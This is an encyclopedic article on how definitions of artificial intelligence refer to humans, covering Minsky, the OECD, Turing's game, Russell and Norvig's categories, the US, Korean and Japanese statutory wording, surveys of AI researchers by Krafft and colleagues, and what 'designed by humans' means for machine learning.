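# Definitions of artificial intelligence and their reference to humans

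## What definitions of AI are for, and where humans appear in them

The term "artificial intelligence" (AI) has named a field of research since the 1950s and now also refers to the computer systems the field has produced. It has no agreed definition. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues, 2020), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gathered definitions from 55 policy papers, research publications and market reports dating from 1955 to 2019. It found that the definitions usually refer to human intelligence or to intelligence in general. Humans also appear in definitions as designers, as the source of a system's goals, or as people whose involvement the system can do without. The choice of definition matters most in law, because a rule about "AI" binds only the makers and users of the systems that the definition covers.

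In *Semantic Information Processing* (1968), a volume of early papers that he edited, Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to do "things that would require intelligence if done by men". In November 2023, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them wealthy democracies, approved another definition. According to the OECD's explanatory article *What is AI?*, it describes an AI system as "a machine-based system" that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The definition's second sentence adds that systems vary in their autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment.

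Minsky's definition describes a science, while the OECD's describes a working system that somebody can buy, switch on or ban. The OECD countries deliberately defined "AI system" rather than "AI" because it is a more tangible notion for policy. The two definitions also cover different machines, if Minsky's is used as a test for machines. A pocket calculator meets Minsky's because a person doing long division has to think. It probably does not meet the OECD's, because it follows steps that its designers fixed and does not infer how to reach an output. This is uncertain because the OECD also counts some systems whose rules people wrote by hand. Few people would say that reading licence plates takes intelligence, since a person needs only eyesight and the alphabet to do it, so a camera that reads them would not meet Minsky's definition. Yet *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young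 and colleagues, 2020) counts plate readers as AI under the 2019 wording of the OECD's definition, because they make recommendations that influence how the police act.

### What a definition has to do

A definition of AI may name a field of research, fix the scope of a law, or set a threshold of capability, and wording that works for one of these purposes can work poorly for another.

Researchers can keep working in a field even if they disagree about what its name covers. The 2016 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project, says that the lack of a precise definition probably helped the field grow. Krafft and colleagues quote this remark but attribute it to the researcher Philip Agre. The linguist Emily Bender is more critical of the name. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) calls it a marketing term from its first use, which let its inventors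 offer a funder a bundle of diverse problems and distance themselves from Norbert Wiener's related work on cybernetics.

A legal definition of AI must let an official tell whether a rule applies to a particular product, because the rule may require someone to stop, register or run a test. Policy writing has often omitted a definition. Krafft and colleagues read 40 policy and ethics documents from 2017 to 2019 and found that 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it. Even the OECD's definition is not ready to be used as law. In the accompanying memorandum, the OECD (2024) limits the definition's aim to establishing what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its own recommendation on AI, and accepts that a particular use may call for further criteria to narrow the definition.

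Some definitions set a threshold for how much a system can do. In a 1988 lecture that Samoili and colleagues excerpt, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the field's goal as machines "more capable than humans" at solving problems and achieving goals. The best-known threshold today is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a label for systems that match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, so human performance determines how capable a system must be to qualify.

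A definition is over-inclusive when it covers systems that a rule was not meant to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses systems that the rule was meant to cover. Suppose a legislature wants safeguards on software that decides claims for public benefits, and it adopts the OECD's wording with no additions. The definition is over-inclusive because the statute now also covers a music service that learns its listeners' tastes, which the OECD gives as an example of an adaptive AI system.

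One real example of under-inclusion comes from earlier research on surveillance technology in city government, reported by Krafft and colleagues. Public employees did not regard licence-plate readers as AI, nor software that uses facial recognition to compare police booking photographs. If those employees had applied a rule about "AI", they would have left out both technologies. The gap came from the employees' own notion of AI rather than a statute's text, but a statute based on that notion would have the same gap. Of 98 AI researchers whom Krafft and colleagues surveyed in 2019, however, 80% agreed at least somewhat that plate readers are AI, and 74% agreed about the photograph software.

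### Turing's game and the Dartmouth proposal

People were measuring machines against humans before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "machine" or "think". He argued that defining them by ordinary usage would mean answering the question with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, one of whom tries to mislead, and has to work out which is the man. Then a computer takes the deceiver's place. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, as Bender also recounts.

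Later writers have often called Turing's imitation game a definition of intelligence, but his text offers little support for that reading. He conceded that the game might be weighted too heavily against the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would also do badly. Passing would therefore be evidence of intelligence, but failing would not rule it out, and a definition would have to classify the machines that fail as well.

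Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) named the field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which sought support for a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to get machines to use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve "problems now reserved for humans". They defined the problem of artificial intelligence as getting a machine to act in "ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

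Minsky's 1968 sentence has the same conditional form, as might be expected from one of the proposal's four authors. The form spares the writer from having to explain intelligence, because readers already judge one another's intelligence and can judge a machine's in the same way. It also leaves open whose judgement counts, and the word "now" in the list of aims ties the border between human and machine problems to the time of writing. In Bender's view, the four called their starting point a conjecture and so evaded having to support it or define its terms.

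### Human or ideal, thinking or behaving

By the 1990s there were many competing definitions of AI. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sorted definitions from eight other textbooks along two dimensions. The first is whether success is measured against human performance or against an ideal of rationality, which roughly means doing the right thing given what one knows. The second is whether the definition concerns thinking or behaviour. The two dimensions give four categories, which Krafft and colleagues filled with more recent definitions from the Alan Turing Institute, Deutsche Telekom, the European Commission and Google.

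| | Behaving | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Human standard** | "The science of making computers do things that require intelligence when done by humans" (Alan Turing Institute) | "The imitation of human intelligence processes by machines, especially computer systems" (Deutsche Telekom) |
| **Ideal standard** | Systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to reach specific goals (European Commission) | "Computer programming that learns and adapts" (Google) |

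The four kinds of definition require different evidence. If the standard is human behaviour, it is enough to observe what the program does, so a program that matches a person's results qualifies even if it uses hard-wired rules. If the standard is human thought, one has to compare the program's reasoning with a person's. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built a program called the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s, compared the steps of its reasoning with those of people solving the same problems. An ideal standard measures correctness instead of similarity to people. Thinking is correct if its inferences are valid, and behaviour is correct if it achieves a specified goal, by any method.

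Researchers mostly work in the ideal row. Krafft and colleagues report that Latanya Sweeney sorted 996 works cited by Russell and Norvig and placed 987 of them there, though a textbook's reading list will reflect its authors' taste. Policy writers lean towards the human row. Krafft and colleagues found the word "human" in 62% of the definitions in policy documents and in 28% of those that AI researchers wrote for the study. Only 18 researchers wrote one, so the 28% is five people. Their second survey, of 86 researchers, is firmer evidence. Given four sample definitions, 65% preferred one of the two with an ideal standard.

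The boundaries between the table's categories are not sharp. Two coders sorting the 18 researchers' definitions agreed at first on only 56% of them. The European Commission's definition is in the ideal row, but it relies on the phrase "intelligent behaviour", and anyone deciding what makes behaviour intelligent may well use humans as the standard.

Counting the word "human" can also misclassify definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition contained the phrase "human-defined objectives", so a keyword search would group it with definitions that compare machines with people, although it makes no such comparison. Krafft and colleagues recommend it to policymakers as an alternative to human-like definitions. The table sorts definitions by their standard of success, and a definition can mention people without using them as that standard.

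### Four references to humans

Minsky's definition uses "men" as the standard of intelligence. The vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, which Samoili and colleagues reprint, also uses humans as the standard when it describes AI through functions "generally associated with human intelligence", such as reasoning and learning. Such definitions assume that the reader knows what human intelligence is. Bender thinks this assumption makes them fail, because she regards human intelligence as an ill-defined concept. She also finds the comparison ambiguous, since a machine might count as AI for doing something that only people could do before, or only once it can do anything that people can.

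Definitions of AI may also refer to people as designers. In 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, described AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, "designed by humans". Samoili and colleagues took this definition as their starting point. The phrase "designed by humans" is about who made a system and does not depend on how intelligent people are.

The OECD's definition of AI described a system's objectives as "human-defined" until the organisation removed the phrase in 2023. Such wording treats people as the source of a system's goals and, by implication, assigns them some of the responsibility. Krafft and colleagues valued it because it makes clear that AI's goals do not originate in the machine.

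Finally, some definitions refer to a human overseer who is absent. The OECD explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after people have delegated the work to it. In 2017, an initiative of the engineers' association IEEE included this absence in the definition itself, describing systems designed "to reduce the necessity for human intervention in our day-to-day lives", as Krafft and colleagues quote it. The reference is easy to miss in the OECD's 2023 text, which contains the word "autonomy" but not "human". Judging how autonomous a system is still requires asking what a person would otherwise have been doing.

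Removing the reference to humans changes some definitions more than others. Without "if done by men", Minsky's definition is nearly circular, because it defines artificial intelligence as the science of making machines do things that require intelligence. Without "designed by humans", the expert group's definition still describes at length systems that take in data about their surroundings, reason about it and choose actions to reach a goal.

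Humans may have more than four roles in definitions of AI. AI4People, a European ethics project, called AI a resource that "can hugely enhance human agency", which makes people the beneficiaries. But that is closer to a hope than a definition, and Krafft and colleagues rightly find it too ambiguous to use in regulation.

### Anthropocentric and anthropomorphic definitions

A definition that takes humans as its standard or point of reference is anthropocentric. Anthropomorphism, by contrast, is the attribution of human traits to something that may lack them. The classic case is ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Bender explains that the program followed simple rules. It swapped first-person and second-person pronouns and added stock phrases, so when a user complained that it hated them, it asked why they thought so. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, a role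 that requires very little knowledge of the world. Users still credited it with understanding, a tendency that people continue to call the ELIZA effect.

A definition can be anthropocentric without being anthropomorphic, as Minsky's is. It measures tasks by what they would demand of a person, and its conditional wording avoids implying that the machine has any intelligence of its own. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute's 2018 definition, reprinted by Samoili and colleagues, doesn't mention humans but is still anthropomorphic. It describes AI as a "computerized system that uses cognition to understand information and solve problems", which attributes cognition and understanding to the machine.

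"Autonomy" can be misread in the same way. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, whom Krafft and colleagues cite, warned that the public takes the word to mean that machines have free will and interests of their own. The OECD uses it to mean that a system can do some of its work without human involvement.

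## Defining AI by likeness to human intelligence

A human-based definition identifies AI by comparing machines with human intelligence, and Minsky's sentence is the usual model. To apply such a definition, one chooses a task that the machine performs and asks whether a person would need intelligence to perform it. If so, the machine counts as AI, regardless of how it performs the task. A legislator or judge with no technical training can therefore use the test, but it often gives odd results for particular machines.

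### Multiplication, chess and protein shapes

Multiplying 347 by 86 on paper takes some intelligence, because a person has to know the tables, keep the columns straight and remember to carry. If AI is defined as a machine doing what takes intelligence in a person, then a pocket calculator counts as AI, and so does a spreadsheet that totals an invoice. Excluding them because long multiplication only requires following rules would also exclude every program ever written, since a person with enough paper and time could follow any program's rules by hand. Whether a task takes intelligence depends on whether one describes it by its result or by the steps that lead to it, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

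Definitions that do not refer to human intelligence can also be over-inclusive. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI Is Agreeing on a Definition*, describes a task force that the New York City Council created in 2017 to address the city's use of AI. Its subject was "automated decision systems". This term does not mention human intelligence, but a city agency argued that the definition might cover formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force was merely trying to define which systems the city should oversee.

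People need planning and judgement to play chess well, so a program that plays it well counts as AI under a definition based on likeness to human intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched enormous numbers of positions using rules that people had written. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (Hawley, 2019) reports that it then easily beat the highest-rated program of the older kind. Both programs count as AI because the definition depends only on the task. A regulator worried about software that its makers cannot fully predict would want to distinguish between them.

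People's opinion of chess has also changed, an example of the AI effect, which is the tendency to stop calling a capability intelligent once machines have it. Researchers noticed this early. Krafft and colleagues quote Donald Michie, who in 1971 used the name AI for whatever problems people could not yet "solve properly by computer", and McCarthy, who complained that nobody calls a thing AI once it works. Hawley offers a "folklore" definition that reflects the same shift, in which AI is a computer doing what "we used to think only a human could do". His example is speech recognition, which many people once regarded as AI. Now that it works on every phone, they may regard it as a tool and say "that's not really AI, that's just" something else.

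Read literally, Minsky's definition should not be affected by this, because it concerns what a person would need, and people need as much intelligence for chess today as they did before 1997. But judgements of how much intelligence a task requires can change. Once a machine has won by search, some people conclude that chess never demanded much intelligence. That conclusion need not be prejudice, since a working program is evidence about what a task involves. It is awkward for a statute, though, because a speech-recognition product could fall outside the law's scope without any change to its code. Products can also come into scope in this way. Hawley points out that fitting a curve to data, which scientists have done for centuries, is now often called machine learning and hence AI.

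The test of whether a person would need intelligence to do the same task fails in another way for protein-structure prediction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and programs such as AlphaFold calculate the likely shape from the sequence. Bender lists such programs among the technologies that people now call AI. Nobody can work out unaided where every atom will sit from a sequence of several hundred amino acids, so one could only guess that a person who managed it would have to be extraordinarily intelligent. Biologists who establish protein shapes in the laboratory certainly need intelligence, but they are doing a different task, starting from different information.

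A partial repair is to keep the human comparison and add other criteria. Bender quotes three questions that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use to clarify what counts as AI:

- Would a person need creative effort or training to perform the task?
- Did the developer specify the system's behaviour directly in code, or did it emerge indirectly, for example from learning?
- Does the system make decisions more or less autonomously, with some flexibility?

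The question about code excludes the calculator and gives a reason to include the protein program, which learned from examples, even though the human comparison doesn't help there. The extra questions, rather than likeness to humans, now mostly decide what counts as AI. The critic Ali Alkhatib, whom Bender also cites, thinks that all such criteria miss the point because they concern how systems are built and ignore their effects on the people who have to deal with them.

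### Human-based wording in force

The United States, South Korea and Japan all have statutes that define AI by reference to human abilities. The American definition is in section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for the 2019 fiscal year, which became law in August 2018. The role of humans varies across its five clauses.

| Clause | What it covers | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems that work in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from data | Absent overseers |
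| 2 | Systems that solve tasks for which "human-like" abilities are necessary, such as cognition, planning or physical action | Standard for the task |
| 3 | Systems "designed to think or act like a human", including neural networks | Model for the design |
| 4 | Techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task" | Implied, if "cognitive" means human cognition |
| 5 | Systems "designed to act rationally" | None |

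Congress wrote the clauses as alternatives and opened the list with the word "includes", so a system needs to meet only one of them. Together, the clauses come close to listing all the approaches in Russell and Norvig's table.

Clause 2 resembles Minsky's definition, but Minsky's condition is about what a person would need to perform a task, while clause 2 apparently covers only tasks that require human-like cognition from any performer, human or machine. Deep Blue won at chess without planning as people do, which suggests that chess does not require human-like planning. On a strict reading, a chess program therefore fails clause 2 because it succeeded by other means, which makes the AI effect part of the statute. The program might still qualify under another clause. Clause 3 gives neural networks as an example of systems designed to resemble people, but an engineer who trains one to predict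 protein shapes has no such aim.

In *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a collection of AI definitions by the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Dalton writes that courts have hardly interpreted this wording. He thinks its breadth suits a defence department that has to coordinate projects and justify budgets over decades, since almost any new technique will fall under at least one clause. But it also lets officials label conventional software as AI to win funding or prestige, which is known as "AI washing". Dalton also notes that the section sets no thresholds, such as how much human oversight is "significant". He considers the wording a poor template for regulation, which needs more precision than budgeting does.

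Congress seems to have meant the wording as a stopgap. It applied only to section 238, which also directed the Secretary of Defense to produce a definition by August 2019. Three months after that deadline, the government still had no official definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019). The wording has remained in place, and Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add a definition of AGI to section 238 without changing the definition of AI.

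The wording is now used well beyond defence. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget adopted it in a memorandum on how federal agencies use AI, and added guidance on how to read it. The guidance excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", such as the calculator and perhaps some chess programs. Under the guidance, no system is too simple to count, so a small statistical model that learns from data can be AI. Systems count with or without human oversight, so the mention of oversight in clause 1 has little effect. The office kept the human-based definition, but officials can settle most doubtful cases by checking how the software works.

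South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 (Aju Business Daily, *AI Basic Act takes effect*). The Act defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and the understanding of language (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). It separately defines an "AI system" as an AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with varying autonomy and adaptability. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, identifies the AI system as the main subject of regulation.

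The human comparison still matters in South Korea, because a system has to be "AI-based" before it can be an AI system. A regulator would be unlikely to agree if a lender argued that its credit-scoring software implements no human ability and merely replaces judgement with statistics, since the Act names loan assessment among the areas where AI can be "high-impact". Others include medical devices, drinking water and hiring. This list shows lawmakers' concerns much more clearly than the definition of AI does. ITIF, an American think tank that campaigns for innovation-friendly rules, objects in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the capability-based half of the wording, the definition of "AI system", is too broad. It wants the National Assembly to confine the term to systems that create novel governance problems.

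Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 defines "AI-related technology" by its capacity to substitute artificially for human intellectual abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement. Substitution is looser than implementation, since a machine can take the place of a person's judgement without judging as a person does. The credit-scoring lender therefore could not argue that its product falls outside the Japanese definition. A company also has less reason to dispute the point, because the Act mainly promotes research and use and carries no penalties.

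### Assumptions behind the comparison

Critics who call it anthropocentric to define AI by its likeness to human intelligence usually object to several assumptions at once, but such definitions depend on some of these assumptions more than others.

One assumption is that intelligence is a single scale on which people, animals and machines all have a place. Bender links this idea to race science and to the belief that one number can represent a person's cognitive abilities. Holm and Banerjee (2024) dispute it in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, a short opinion piece. Dogs process sounds and smells much better than people do, so people can rank themselves above dogs only after choosing which tasks matter. Holm and Banerjee also borrow an argument from the AI researcher François Chollet, who concludes that no system can be intelligent in general. He bases this on the "no free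 lunch" theorem, which states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because "every possible problem" includes a vast number with no pattern to find, and performance on those doesn't matter to anyone. The comparison with dogs is enough to show that a ranking depends on the choice of tasks.

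Minsky's definition can still work if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, because it only requires judging, one task at a time, whether a person would need intelligence to do it. Phrases such as "human-level intelligence" depend more on such a scale.

Another assumption is that abilities that occur together in people also occur together in other systems. Someone who plays chess like a grandmaster can also explain a move, recognise a friend and find the way home. Deep Blue played chess at that level but could do none of these other things. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers map a space of possible systems, including people, other animals and machines, which differ in many separate respects and with many discontinuities between them. He rejected both a single line dividing things with minds from things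 without and a smooth progression from simple minds to complex ones. On this view, abilities that occur together in people may well occur separately in other systems.

The Korean definition is unclear because it lists five human abilities after the words "such as" without specifying how many a system must have. If one is enough, much ordinary software arguably qualifies because it implements "reasoning". If a system needs all five, chess programs and protein programs are both excluded. Bender sees a commercial interest in the confusion, because selling protein prediction, chess and translation under one name suggests a single technology that can learn anything. In her view, they are separate, purpose-built systems. Her description fits those examples, but it fits large language models less well, since a single model can translate, summarise and write code.

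The human comparison also misleads people who assume that what is hard for humans is hard for machines. Holm and Banerjee quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's summary of the field's experience, "easy things are hard and hard things are easy". Their example is a program that learns to recognise cows from photographs. It starts without a concept of an animal, and most of the cows in its photographs stand in pastures, so the simplest feature for it to learn may be the colour of the background. It may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach, which a child would recognise at once. They also describe a cancer classifier that relied on whether the picture contained a ruler, because only the pictures of positive cases had one.

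This assumption weakens the three-step test more than the other two assumptions do. A person needs no special intelligence to recognise a cow, so the test would exclude the image program and include the calculator, although the image program was much harder to build and is much harder to predict. A task's difficulty for people is also a poor guide to danger. Holm and Banerjee observe that killer robots need not be highly intelligent to threaten a society.

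In *On Computational Wings* (1998), Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes thought that the ambition to imitate human intelligence held AI back, as imitating birds had held back the inventors of flying machines. Powered flight came from people who studied lift and control, and a test that required a flying machine to pass for a bird would have rejected the aeroplane. The analogy is persuasive as advice to engineers but less helpful for writing a definition, because anyone can check whether a machine is in the air without mentioning birds, and intelligence has no equally plain description that leaves people out. The nearest candidate is probably Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, quoted by Holm and Banerjee, which measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", though someone still has to choose the goals and the environments.

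Holm and Banerjee would rather avoid the word and speak of "an optimizer" or "a planner". Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, thinks it is too late for that. He prefers to define "AI" better, because it is an umbrella term that already lets scientists and the public talk about the same large developments.

### Crediting machines with too much

Besides the objection that human-based definitions judge machines by an unsuitable standard, some critics object that they make machines seem more like humans than they are. David Watson, in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argued that writers greatly overstate the resemblance between neural networks and human thought. He considered humanising algorithms misleading at best and dangerous at worst, because it makes the ethical problems they raise harder to understand.

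Bender explains why the habit is so hard to break. To understand a text, people consider what its author knows and believes and work out what the author must have been trying to convey by choosing those words, rather than relying on the words alone. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do the same with text from a machine. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw ELIZA's rules would realise that it understood nothing, but his secretary still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

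Knowing how a program works does not fully protect people from this. Hawley, a physicist, admits to cheering on a small neural network as it "learned" to add binary numbers. He had written many programs that solve equations by repeated approximation, which is mathematically much the same thing, and had never thought of them as learning. His enthusiasm faded somewhat when he rebuilt the network's calculations in a spreadsheet, but returned two years later when he showed the original to students.

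Some statutory wording encourages the same error. A system that meets the Korean definition has legally implemented human abilities, which may include judgement and understanding. Minsky's conditional wording does not imply this. But Watson, Bender and Hawley describe how people react to chatbots, research papers and demonstrations, and few members of the public read statutory definitions. Any harm from a legal definition is more likely to come from officials who take a phrase such as "think or act like a human" as a description of what they are buying.

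### The case for keeping the comparison

O'Shaughnessy sees a trade-off between two kinds of definition. Capability-based definitions, which identify AI by what a system technically does, give companies and courts the precision they need, but human-based definitions adapt better to new technology. His evidence is the arrival of programs that generate images and text. The OECD's 2019 wording mentioned only "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably left these programs out until later drafters in the EU added "content" to the list. A human-based definition, such as the one he quotes from an American defence strategy, "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", needed no amendment because people normally need intelligence to paint and write.

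He also argues that human-based wording, by playing down technical traits, keeps attention on the social setting in which people use a system. One of his examples supports this more strongly than he says. When British school exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, regulators derived grades from teachers' assessments and historical data, using decades-old statistical methods. The bias in the results caused an outcry and high-level resignations. A definition written for complex modern systems would have excluded this algorithm, but a human-based one would probably have covered it, because people need judgement to grade a pupil. However, human-based wording mentions only the ability that a machine replaces, not the people its decisions affect. South Korea's list of high-impact areas directs attention to them much more reliably.

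Dahlke defends the comparison for a slightly different reason. He argues that technical methods change so fast that any definition based on them would have to keep changing, whereas human behaviour is a stable frame of reference. But he also says that what counts as AI depends on people's expectations, which vary with time and context. This is the AI effect described more favourably. The two claims are compatible only if one separates human abilities, which are fairly stable, from people's opinions about which of them amount to intelligence.

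Dahlke is more convincing on the weaknesses of capability-based definitions. A program that fits a straight line to data takes in information, pursues a goal (making the errors small) and improves as more data arrive, so it technically meets many of these definitions. Excluding it because a person has to choose the variables does not draw a clear border, since some slightly more advanced methods choose variables themselves. Dahlke ends by combining the two approaches. His definition starts with machine-based systems that process inputs, infer concepts and generate outputs, and adds that their purpose is to automate human labour or augment human intelligence. It refers to people as the beneficiaries of the technology and does not require the machine to resemble them.

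O'Shaughnessy proposes that the legislature pass a broad, human-based definition and that a regulator, who can act faster, write precise, capability-based ones for particular problems. The American arrangement of 2025 looks much like this, with section 238(g) as the broad definition and the budget office's exclusions as the precise part, although Congress did not plan it that way. The arrangement depends on the regulator keeping its part up to date.

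### What researchers and policy documents prefer

Most of the evidence about who uses which kind of definition comes from two surveys that Krafft and colleagues ran in May and July 2019. They advertised the surveys on international AI mailing lists and at universities, and kept only respondents who identified as AI researchers or published at one of five leading conferences. This left 98 people in one survey and 86 in the other.

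The 98 researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each was based on AI. They had no definition to work from.

| Technology | Researchers who agreed at least somewhat that it is AI |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automated licence-plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photographs | 74% |
| Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner | 60% |
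| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

The researchers disagreed substantially only about the Roomba, so people who cannot agree on a definition of AI can still agree on most examples. The researchers' answers also do not follow the three-step test. Most of them counted both the licence plate reader and the Roomba as AI, although reading a licence plate and vacuuming a floor take little intelligence in a person.

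Of the 18 researchers in this survey who wrote their own definition, 72% emphasised an ideal standard, such as achieving a specified goal, over resemblance to people. Of the 86 researchers in the other survey, 66% said ideal characteristics were the most important kind for AI, almost the same share as had preferred an ideal sample definition.

Krafft and colleagues then repeated both surveys with 108 and 44 researchers, whom they found through social media, colleagues and respondents who passed on the link. The results were similar, which is some evidence that the mailing lists had not produced a very unusual sample. The check was not fully independent, however, because recruitment started from the investigators' own contacts.

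In an earlier count, from 2003, Latanya Sweeney likewise placed 99% of the works that Russell and Norvig cite on the rational side. That is far more than the two-thirds in the surveys, perhaps because a researcher can build goal-seeking programs and still think of AI as imitating people. Sweeney's count was part of a critique. She thought the term "AI" had too many conflicting meanings, and found that textbooks published only a few years apart shared few references.

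Krafft and colleagues also examined 40 English-language policy documents from AlgorithmWatch's inventory of AI ethics guidelines. Three people classified the definitions independently, and at least two agreed in 95% of cases. Of the definitions, 57% emphasised comparison with human thought or behaviour. A British parliamentary committee, for instance, described AI as tools that "simulate elements of human behaviour", and an American industry group called it "inspired by the human mind". By comparison, at most about 35% of the 86 researchers had preferred a human-based sample definition. The gap is real but moderate, and the policy figure rests on only about 25 documents that offered a definition.

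Krafft and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that human-based definitions may lead policymakers to worry about future machines and neglect those already in use. They cite another part of the first survey, in which 83% of researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant issues for AI, 82% agreed that economic inequality was, and only 42% agreed that threats to humanity's existence were. Many linked the photograph software and Siri to discrimination. These answers show that researchers in 2019 saw systems already in use as a source of social problems. To show that documents with human-based definitions ignored such systems, Krafft and colleagues would have had to compare each document's definition with its recommendations. People have also come to associate human-like AI less with the distant future since 2019, because millions now converse with chatbots.

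The documents in the study were mostly guidelines and reports, and binding laws written since then follow a more mixed pattern. Dahlke sorted prominent policy definitions by approach, including those of the OECD, the EU's draft AI Act and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. He classed most of them as rationalistic, his term for the ideal standard, and the Alan Turing Institute's was one of the few exceptions. Congress moved in the same direction with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 and defines AI as "a machine-based system" (quoted in Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). South Korea and Japan chose human-based wording several years later, though South Korea paired it with a capability-based definition of the systems it regulates. These examples are not a full survey, but they suggest that the preference found in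 2019 does not extend to legislation in general.

The United States still has both human-based and machine-based definitions of AI in force. In 2025, the Office of Management and Budget chose the human-based wording of 2018 over the machine-based wording of 2021 to define AI for federal agencies. It took its definition of "AI system" from another statute, which excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation.

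## Defining AI as something humans design

A definition can leave out the comparison with human intelligence and still mention people as the makers of AI. The best-known example is "systems designed by humans", from the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (December 2018). The group, which had 52 members from academia, industry and civil society, started from the European Commission's wording of April 2018, which described systems that "display intelligent behaviour" and did not mention who made them. The group moved away from the word "intelligence" because it considered the word vague for both humans and machines, but it did not explain why it added "designed by humans".

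The phrase "designed by humans" excludes people and animals that might otherwise fit the 2018 definition. The rest of that definition describes systems that, "given a complex goal", perceive their environment, interpret data, reason and decide on the best action. A sheepdog told to pen a flock arguably does all of that, and so does the shepherd, but humans designed neither. In April 2019 the group published a new version, which Samoili and colleagues reprint. It limits AI systems to software "and possibly also hardware", which already rules out dogs and shepherds, so "designed by humans" excludes very little in this version. The group kept the phrase anyway and added a footnote explaining that people design AI systems directly but may also use AI techniques "to optimise their design".

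The footnote covers an engineer who uses a program to find the best settings for a system she has planned. It less clearly covers a program that does the planning, because "optimise" suggests that a human design already exists.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that humans designed a system can mean that a person started the process that produced it, that people chose its properties, or that a person is answerable for it. With a kettle, all three are usually true, so nobody needs to separate them. An engineer starts the project, decides how much water the kettle holds and when it switches off, and works for a company that is answerable for any burns it causes.

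With machine learning, engineers can design a system without deciding everything it does. The expert group's example is a machine that cleans a floor when it is dirty. Engineers provide many pictures of floors, each labelled clean or dirty. A neural network, which consists of small processing units joined by weighted connections, turns each picture into an answer, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the answers and the labels. The engineers then test the network on new pictures. They chose the pictures, the labels and the arrangement of the units, but the procedure set the weights, which determine what the machine does with a given floor. If all the dirty floors in the pictures were dark, the machine might scrub a dark floor that was already clean, although nobody decided that it should.

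Developers use machine learning largely because they cannot choose all of a system's behaviour. The expert group describes machine learning as suitable for problems that "cannot be precisely specified". The European Parliament briefing *How artificial intelligence works* (2019) describes algorithms that improve "without humans directly encoding their expertise".

How much of an AI system's behaviour people choose depends on how it is trained. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain how to apply the definition in the EU AI Act, give several examples. For a spam filter, people label emails as spam or not spam, and so decide case by case what the filter should learn. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and needs no labels because the text itself contains the right answers. A robot arm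 can learn to grasp objects by trial and error, with people choosing what to reward but not the movements. The OECD accepts that training may give a system forms of inference that its developers did not envisage, and that engineers may not know what objectives are implicit in the data.

No designer chooses every detail. The engineer of a steel bridge does not decide where each grain of the metal lies, but she can calculate before construction how much weight the bridge will carry. The developers of a large neural network mostly find out what it can do by testing it. *Search versus design*, an essay on an online forum, examines how the process of building an air conditioner differs from the search used in machine learning. Breeding may be a closer comparison than engineering. A breeder of sheepdogs picks the parents and keeps the puppies that herd well, but does not plan the dogs' nervous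 systems. If breeding counts as design, then so does training, but the word then means little more than starting a process with an aim in mind.

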